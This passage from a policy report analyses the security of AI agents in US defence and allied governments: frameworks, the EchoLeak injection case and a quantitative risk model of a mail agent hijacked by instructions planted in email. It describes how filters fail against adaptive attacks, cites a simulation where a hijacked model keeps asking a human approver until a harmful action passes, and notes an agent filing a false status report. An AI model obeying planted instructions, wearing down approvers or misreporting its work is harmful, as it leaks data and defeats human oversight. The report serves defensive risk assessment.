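There seems to have been no public sign of the section 1512 policy by early December 2026. In mid-July, a month after the deadline, the CIO's public list of policies included the 2025 tailoring guide but no new department-wide AI security policy. That absence is weak evidence that no such policy exists, because the CIO's office keeps some memos behind a login and the department could have issued the policy later. Congress also did not require the department to publish the report due in August.

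A narrower department instruction on software has been in force since 8 September 2026. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that developers must treat AI-written code as unverified input. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety, and each project must record which models and versions it used. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, tools for proprietary software development must also meet the security requirements in the tailoring guide and have formal approval. Those requirements are therefore binding for coding tools, but the instruction does not cover an agent that reads a staff officer's mail unless it also helps to write software.

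Training is moving in a similar direction. *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026), published on 17 November, reports a senior official's description of the department's plans. The plans concern security specialists, but most of the people who build agents on GenAI.mil are not specialists.

In October the department also issued standard contract terms for language models, but under an order on "unbiased AI" rather than section 1513. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* explains that a supplier has 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that may break the rules on truthfulness or neutrality. Contracting staff can ask for details of a model's training, evaluations and safeguards. They could also ask for attack success rates this way, although the guidance has a different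 purpose.

### The presidential orders of June 2026

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) directs agencies to strengthen their cyber defences and gives the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 30 days to act. It also orders a classified test of advanced models' hacking abilities and a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. It rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

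An agency can't use the classified test to judge its own assistant, because the test measures what a model could do to other computers, not whether it follows instructions in a hostile email. The order doesn't cover prompt injection or an assistant's permissions.

Three days later the president signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which covers the military and the intelligence agencies and replaced an earlier memorandum. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) lists the new memorandum's four "pillars" as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* reports that agencies must use contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system the agencies rely on.

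That clause addresses the risk that a supplier will change the model, but it is hard to apply to a rented service because a supplier that can replace a model to fix a weakness can also replace it for other reasons. A workable contract would forbid changes without the agency's consent, except to fix urgent security holes. A dedicated copy such as Claude Gov, which Anthropic can't alter after delivery, comes closer to the memorandum's wording.

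### Standards and allied governments

NIST is adapting its control catalogue to AI through overlays, which select controls for a particular kind of system and explain how to apply them. In August 2025 NIST proposed separate overlays for generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. In January 2026 its AI centre, CAISI, asked the public for information on securing agents, and in February NIST launched an initiative on agent standards.

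The instruction to validate input is vague, and an overlay could replace it with a test that suits an assistant, such as a required number of adaptive attacks. Overlays are not binding by themselves, but section 1513 could give them legal force because it requires the Pentagon to draw on NIST's publications as far as feasible. Defence contractors would then have to follow whatever the Pentagon adopted.

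The European standards body ETSI published its technical specification TS 104 223 in April 2025, building on a British code of practice. It has since turned the specification into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners include version 2.1.1 in their reading list. The standard sets baseline security requirements for an AI system from design to disposal. Developers are to test a major update as though it were a new model, and to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, so a ministry that wants these protections should write the standard into its contracts.

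Australia added rules on AI agents to its government AI standard on 4 June 2026. The addendum, which the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) describes as best practice for government agencies, covers memory, evaluation, human oversight and ways to pause or shut down an agent. The DTA's announcement doesn't mention prompt injection. Its examples include agents that gather information so staff can approve applications for services, and these applications may contain sensitive personal details.

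Britain's Ministry of Defence set out binding internal rules for AI in November 2024 in a directive called JSP 936. The directive makes named senior officers responsible for AI and requires project teams to manage ethical, legal and safety risks. For cyber security, the ministry has moved from one-off accreditation to Secure by Design, under which the people who run a programme remain responsible for its risks throughout its life. This suits a changing assistant better than a single approval, but it gives people who want the programme to succeed more influence over how its risks are judged.

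### ATLAS, a common vocabulary

ATLAS, a public catalogue run by the US non-profit MITRE, gives agencies the shared names they need to compare attacks on AI. It sorts attacks by the attacker's aim at each stage, such as gaining access or stealing data, and lists the techniques used for each. The Pentagon's tailoring guide relies on it heavily, and the Five Eyes agencies recommend it for threat models.

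In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, an analyst could record the hostile email as indirect prompt injection and the image address as a route for stealing data. Another agency that later found the same injection with a different route for the data would recognise what the cases had in common.

In May 2026 the Five Eyes agencies warned that ATLAS concentrated on weaknesses of language models and might miss attacks unique to agents. MITRE had begun to fill this gap in October 2025, when it added techniques such as poisoning an agent's memory. But because ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks, it doesn't naturally cover accidental harm, such as when a clerk's honest question produces a secret or a supplier's well-meant update weakens a model.

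The Five Eyes agencies also recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which starts from the harm to avoid instead of a list of attacks. For an agent that pays invoices, the analysis might go as follows:

1. The harm is that public money goes to a stranger.
2. This happens if the agent pays an account whose number came from an unverified document.
3. Ordinary software must therefore refuse any account that is missing from the register of approved suppliers.

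Nobody has to predict the attacker's wording to arrive at this rule. It works equally well if the agent misreads a digit.

### What the frameworks cover

The table compares the US laws and the executive order with the guidance and the standard that go into more detail about attacks.

| Instrument | Injection | Permissions | Aggregation | Poisoning | Supplier change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 (binding on the Pentagon) | Named | Not named | Only data leakage | Not named, but tampering is | Security throughout the system's life |
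| Section 1513 (binding on the Pentagon; on contractors once it issues rules) | Not named | Not named | Only unintended exposure | Named | Continuous monitoring |
| Section 1533 (binding on the Pentagon) | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | The coming framework must set validation periods |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 (binding on agencies) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Pentagon tailoring guide (mostly optional) | Through ATLAS | Through ordinary access controls | Partly, by reviewing outputs | Through ATLAS | Partly, at updates and reauthorisation |
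| Five Eyes guidance (advice) | Yes | Yes, in detail | Only as a store worth stealing | Yes | Partly, through version control and repeated tests |
| ETSI EN 304 223 (voluntary) | Named as a risk | Yes | No specific rule | Named as a risk | New tests after major updates |

Permissions are the clearest example of binding rules being less detailed than unenforceable guidance. The three binding sections don't name them, while the Five Eyes guidance, which is unenforceable, covers them at length. The Pentagon could address permissions in the policy that section 1512 requires, because the section's list of threats is a minimum.

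The most common gap in these documents is aggregation, the risk that an assistant's honest answer reveals a secret by combining pieces of information. The March 2026 notice on classified information doesn't cover this risk, and the Five Eyes agencies use the word to mean that the data an agent collects become a target for theft. A department could meet every requirement in these documents and still have an assistant that works out which units are unready.

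### Agents for low-risk tasks only

The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to use AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise reversibility and risk containment over efficiency. The US National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of Defense, co-wrote this advice.

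Even before the guidance appeared, staff had built more than 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil, which may handle CUI. An agent that drafts an after-action report from CUI may be doing a low-risk task, because a person checks the draft, but the task is still sensitive. Under a strict reading of the guidance, the department shouldn't use an agent for it.

The department isn't necessarily ignoring the advice altogether. The guidance concerns systems that plan and act with little supervision, and many of the "agents" on GenAI.mil may only produce text. The guidance also has no legal force, and it acknowledges that agents already support mission-critical work in defence. But the department plans to use agents on classified networks, where every task is sensitive. If it considers the advice too cautious for that work, it should explain which safeguards justify the exception.

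### The case for speed and the case for restraint

Supporters of speed argue that delay is also dangerous. In a January 2026 strategy memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth said that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Carroll reports that he has also called slow authorisations and similar barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". She quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because of software while critical fixes awaited approval. She also writes that Ukraine kept fighting under Russian cyberattacks partly because it could adopt commercial technology quickly.

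Supporters of restraint argue that the Pentagon is taking on dangers it can't yet control. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, told DefenseScoop that the department is moving to deploy powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place", with possibly catastrophic consequences for national security. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, also quotes her Republican co-sponsor, Jim Banks, who warns that adversaries are working just as quickly to steal American technology and "exploit any weak link".

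Neither critics of slow authorisation nor supporters of restraint have good figures. Carroll looked for data on how long authorisations take and found no benchmarks, so the evidence of harmful delay comes mostly from people who have been through the process. Supporters of restraint can't cite a confirmed hijacking of a government assistant. Congress has avoided choosing between speed and restraint. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the security benefits, and another section of the same act sets mandatory timelines for authorising cloud services.

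The case for speed is most convincing for security fixes, since attackers can now exploit a published patch within hours. It is also reasonable for assistants that only write text for a person to check, because the agency can withdraw them if they work poorly. It is much weaker for permissions to pay, delete or send. An agency can move fast without granting those on the first day, and it may be unable to reverse the harm if it grants them too early. The Five Eyes agencies' proposal to extend an agent's access in stages would let a department adopt the product quickly and its riskier functions later.

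Collecting some of the information that restraint requires need not delay deployment either. The Senate bill from Banks and Gillibrand would make AI suppliers with Pentagon deals worth $100 million or more report national security incidents, such as stolen model weights, within 72 hours. They would also have to report a weakness or worrying behaviour within seven days of learning it was material, and confirm at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. A separate draft from the House Armed Services Committee for the 2027 defence act would create a Pentagon programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The Senate bill's threshold would exclude many makers of small tools that connect to agents, even though the Five Eyes agencies' hypothetical procurement incident began with such a tool.

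## Calculating the risk and deciding when to revise it

An official who authorises an assistant accepts its residual risk for a year or more, but testers usually report how often an attack succeeds in one attempt. The calculation for converting that per-attempt rate into a risk for the whole period is short, but its assumptions are easy to get wrong.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and no attempt affects any other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

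1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1 percent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, because 0.99 to the power of 100 is about 0.37. If p is 0.1 percent, the chance is about 10 percent after 100 attempts and 63 percent after 1,000. An attacker therefore has to send ten times as many emails to have the same chance against a model that is ten times as resistant, which is a real obstacle if they write each one by hand but a small one if they use a script.

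Test reports use similar names for different quantities. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) distinguishes the ordinary attack success rate from "Success@N", the share of test cases in which at least one of N attempts works. The formula's p must be a per-attempt rate. Opus 5's rate in the Gray Swan test rose tenfold between one attempt and 15, so an assessor who entered the 15-attempt rate would make p ten times too high.

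### When attempts aren't independent

The formula overstates the risk when attempts share a cause of failure. For example, attempts to hijack 100 agents might succeed 1 percent of the time on average. If all the agents are equally vulnerable, attackers will hijack about 63 of them within 100 attempts on each. If attacks always work on one agent and never on the other 99, the average is the same, but attackers will hijack only that one.

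Real results lie between these extremes. In Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5, 0.56 percent of attempts succeeded, with 200 attempts per scenario. The formula predicts at least one success in 27 of the 40 scenarios, but there were successes in only 13. For computer use, it predicts at least one success in nine of 14 scenarios, but there were successes in only one. In CAISI's older experiment, the success rate was 57 percent. If attempts had been independent, it would have risen to almost 100 percent after 25 tries, but the measured average was 80 percent.

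These gaps mean that the risk is concentrated in a few scenarios, so an assessor should apply the formula to each scenario separately. In the one computer-use scenario where the defences failed, about one attempt in 13 worked. At that rate, at least one of 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) found both patterns in small open-weight models. One planted phrase worked on a 1.5-billion-parameter model about half the time, and repeated attempts were nearly independent. Against a 7-billion-parameter model whose tool calls had to pass a set of checks, the attacker succeeded in about 23 percent of tasks after one attempt and still 23 percent after ten, because the attack worked on the same tasks each time.

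When targets differ in this way, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a better way to extrapolate. They assume that the chance of success varies between targets according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If n attempts per target have broken a share S of the targets, the predicted share after N attempts is:

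1 − (1 − S) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α is estimated from the same test data, and is small when attacks almost never succeed against many of the targets. Suppose 100 attempts break 20 percent of the targets. The predicted share after 1,000 attempts is 36 percent if α is 0.1, but 68 percent if α is 0.4. Feng and colleagues used results from 100 attempts to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error below 2 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler method. Their targets were harmful requests that a jailbreak tries to make the model answer, so the method still needs testing on planted instructions.

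Independence also fails when the attacker learns, and then the formula understates the risk. Suppose an attacker starts with a 0.1 percent chance of success per email and doubles it after every 20 emails by studying what went wrong. The chance of at least one success in 100 emails is then 46 percent, rather than the 10 percent the formula gives. An attacker may do most of this learning on a public product, making perhaps a thousand attempts there before sending the agency a hostile email.

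### What a clean test shows

If testers attack an agent 300 times, independently, and never succeed, the 95 percent upper bound on the true success rate, p, is the value at which 300 straight failures would happen only 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives about 1 percent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons who had not yet seen a certain complication estimate this bound by dividing 3 by the number of operations.

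A clean test of this size is therefore still consistent with a 1 percent success rate, which would give a 63 percent chance of a hijacking within 100 attempts. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent to the same standard takes 2,995 clean trials, and ruling out 0.01 percent takes almost 30,000.

The trials also have to be independent, and test attacks often aren't. If testers write 12 attacks and make 25 variants of each, they have 300 emails but only 12 distinct attacks. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per attack and ρ measures how similarly the variants perform. With 25 variants and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 300 trials count as about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 percent to roughly 3.4 percent.

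An expert who tries 100 wordings and adapts each one to the last result has run one trial, not 100. A single failed campaign can still be strong evidence that a system is safe. In an illustration by Kaur, a team breaks 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones, so its failure cuts the odds that a system is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If the team instead breaks 85 percent of safe systems, its failure cuts those odds by only a third. An agency can estimate the team's skill by first having it attack a copy of the agent with the safeguards switched off. If the team can't break that copy, its failure against the real agent is only weak evidence that the agent is safe.

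These bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test. No number of fixed prompts would have revealed the weaknesses that Nasr and colleagues found with adaptive ones.

### A mail agent, worked through

In this example, an agent handles a logistics office's mail on an unclassified network that holds CUI. It reads incoming messages, searches the office's shared folder and sends replies. An outsider who wants the draft contracts in that folder sends emails with a planted instruction to forward the contracts. All the inputs below are invented for illustration.

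| Step | Illustrative chance | How an agency could estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the hostile text | 50% | Send harmless marked emails from outside and count how many reach the model |
| The model obeys, having read it | 1% | Run adaptive attacks on the agency's own configuration |
| The instruction meets a usable permission | 80% | Compare what such instructions ask for with the agent's tools and access |
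| The theft escapes detection until the data have left | 50% | Have testers send out dummy files |

Multiplying the four gives 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.002, or 0.2 percent per email. If the outsider sends 100 emails in a year, the chance of at least one theft is about 18 percent.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is measured assuming that the earlier steps have happened. If the office adds a filter that catches 90 percent of all test attacks, the risk may fall by much less than 90 percent, because an email that sounds enough like office routine to persuade the model may also get past the filter, as happened in the EchoLeak attack. If the filter misses every email that the model would obey, it doesn't reduce the risk at all. Testers should therefore measure the filter on the attacks that worked without it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture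 Is Structurally Required* (2026) makes a similar point about layered safeguards in a care robot, where simply multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the layers are independent. It calculates bounds from how often the layers fail together, which requires detailed records of each run.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining upper bounds compounds their pessimism, as happens when a cautious assessor enters one at every step. With upper bounds of 80, 2.9, 100 and 80 percent, the yearly risk in the example rises from 18 to 85 percent, and the official can't tell how much of that is danger and how much is caution. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being candid instead of conservative, which here means entering the best estimate and reporting its uncertainty separately.

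A department with many agents also needs to know the expected number of thefts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures by multiplying the number of queries by the failure probability. If 50 offices run the same agent and each receives 100 hostile emails a year, the department should expect 50 × 100 × 0.002 = 10 thefts a year. Because the agents share a model, the thefts might not be spread evenly. The department could see none for two years and then lose files from dozens of offices in a week.

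The last step is to factor in the cost of a theft. If a theft would cost $2 million in investigations and repeated tenders, the expected loss for one office is 18 percent of that, or about $360,000 a year. This calculation works only for losses that the office can absorb. If the folder also shows which units are short of ammunition, a theft could lead to deaths, which can't be averaged against staff time. For such data, the official has to set a limit on the worst loss, however unlikely it is.

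### A more resistant model or fewer permissions

The office could switch to a model that obeys half as often, or it could remove the agent's permission to send data out and have staff send the replies themselves. Suppose the second option leaves a 2 percent chance that administrators have overlooked another way out, such as image addresses or web searches. Unlike the model's obedience, the existence of such a route doesn't vary from email to email.

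| | Agent as built | Model obeys half as often | Permission to send removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft in a year | 18% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Expected loss | $360,000 | $190,000 | $7,000 |
| Chance of theft if the attacker finds wording that the original model obeys half the time | Over 99% | Over 99% | 2% |

The last row matters most against a skilled attacker, because better wording cancels the benefit of the more resistant model but can't create a route out of the network. If removing the permission means that 20 people each spend ten more minutes a day sending mail, the office loses about 830 hours a year, or $50,000 at $60 an hour. On these figures, removing it is still worthwhile. The agent could also do other harm, such as hiding an urgent message, which needs a separate calculation.

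Aljumaily and colleagues compared both approaches in 13 simulated tasks. Without a defence, the 7-billion-parameter model carried out the attacker's goal in 86 percent of cases. A warning in its instructions reduced this to 55 percent. The strictest control outside the model, a program that allowed only the actions the user's task required, reduced it to 8 percent, even though the model still attempted the attacker's action in 84 percent of cases. The remaining successful attacks all came from one task, in which the agent had permission to write a status report and wrote a false one.

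In a test by Aljumaily and colleagues, marking untrusted text and adding a detector stopped every attack on the larger model. This result favours defences around the model's input, but the attacks were fixed in advance and both models were far weaker than current commercial ones. The same detector failed completely in a simulation of attackers who adapt over 25 attempts, because they assumed that it would weaken with each attempt. Their own test of the larger model contradicts that assumption. Their evidence for limiting permissions is stronger, provided that the programming is careful. Of 33 working variations on the attacks, a simple check of each tool call would have let through 18, a more thorough check six, and the strictest control one.

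### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Critics can object that such calculations treat attacks as random, when a state adversary chooses how often to attack, studies the target and saves its best method until it needs it. A figure such as 18 percent may therefore make a guess seem more precise than it is.

The worked example supports them. Suppose the 1 percent obedience rate came from three successes in 300 independent attempts. The 95 percent range for the true rate is then about 0.2 to 2.9 percent, which puts the yearly risk between 4 and 44 percent. If the number of hostile emails could also be anywhere from ten to 1,000, the risk ranges from under 1 percent to over 99 percent, which is too wide a range for an official to base an approval on.

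The alternative is to assume that the attacker will hijack the agent and judge only the consequence. David C's advice to treat an injection as direct access to the agent's tools leads to a simple procedure:

1. Assume that the model obeys every instruction the attacker sends.
2. List everything it could then do with its tools and access rights.
3. Ask how bad each action would be and whether anyone could undo it.
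4. Remove or limit permissions until the agency could live with the worst action left.
5. If that isn't possible, don't use a language model for the task.

The worst case for the mail agent as built is the loss of everything in the folder. An agency that can't accept that loss must either remove the agent's permission to send mail or deny it access to the contracts. It can decide this without knowing how often attacks succeed.

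The repeated-attempt formula applies to the people guarding an agent as well as to its model. In another simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a hijacked model could ask a human approver again and again. The approver caught 90 percent of harmful requests when fresh, but with no other control in place, the model always got a severe action through eventually. When software refused every request after the first in each task, the model got one through in only 17 percent of cases.

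Assuming a hijack has drawbacks too. It treats a model that follows one planted instruction in ten the same as one that follows one in 10,000, so it gives an agency no reason to buy the better model. Applied strictly, it would also rule out many useful agents whose worst case is serious but very unlikely. And someone still has to judge how likely it is that a permission limit has a gap.

Probabilities remain useful for comparing options, because a comparison can be reliable even when its figures aren't. In the mail example, as long as the chance of an overlooked route is below 50 percent, removing the permission prevents more thefts than halving obedience, whatever the other inputs are. An agency should therefore assume a hijack when it decides what an agent may do, especially if a state might attack it. Within those limits, it can use estimated probabilities to choose between models and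 decide how much to spend on detection.

### When to reopen the assessment

Any of these estimates can become outdated while the authorisation is still valid. According to the DoD tailoring guide, adding a model to an approved system typically doesn't require a new authorisation, but a change in the system's risk posture should require one. The authorising official makes the final decision. Security staff should scan for vulnerabilities whenever they add a model and must review the controls at least once a year. For an assistant, the official also needs attack results before deciding whether the risk has changed.

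The Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct in September 2025, and it is meant to react faster. MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* describes it as a replacement for the older framework, with five phases from design to operations. In DoD's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, continuous monitoring supports continuous authorisation, and a watch officer can decide to disconnect a system when the risk is high. This arrangement would suit assistants, because disconnecting one can't wait for a full review.

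The table suggests how an agency could apply it to the mail agent.

| Event | What to retest | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Obedience, with new adaptive attacks as well as the old ones | The authorising official, before staff switch |
| New tool or wider permission | The worst action a hijacked agent could take | The authorising official if the agent could send, delete or pay; otherwise the system's owner |
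| New data source | Who can write to it, and what its contents reveal in combination with other files | The data's owner, and the authorising official if outsiders can write to it or the result is more sensitive |
| New user group | What an ordinary member's account can find, and whose rights the agent uses | The system's owner, with the owners of the data |
| Published attack on this or a similar product | That attack and several variations, within days | The watch officer can disconnect the agent; the authorising official decides when it returns |
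| Jump in measured attacker capability | Obedience, the expected number of attempts and the speed of detection | The authorising official, on advice from threat analysts |

The official should set the tolerable risk before the results come in. Suppose the limit for the mail agent is a 20 percent chance of theft in a year. If a new model follows 3 percent of planted instructions instead of 1 percent, the risk rises from 18 to 45 percent. The office then has to keep the old version until it removes a permission or finds a better safeguard.

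Small changes are much harder to detect. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 trials of each model for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. An agency that reruns 300 attacks after each update will catch a serious decline but could easily miss a doubling of a low rate. This is another reason to set permissions so that a doubling would be tolerable.

A jump in attackers' capability is the easiest event to overlook, because nothing in the agency's system changes. AISI's measure of models' hacking ability was doubling about every five months in early 2026, so an agency could retest at each doubling instead of waiting for the annual review. The measure covers hacking in general, so the agency can't derive a new obedience rate from it. Better automation also lets attackers send more emails. If the number of hostile emails rose from 100 to 500 a year,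 the chance of theft from the mail agent would rise from 18 to 63 percent, even if each email were no more convincing.
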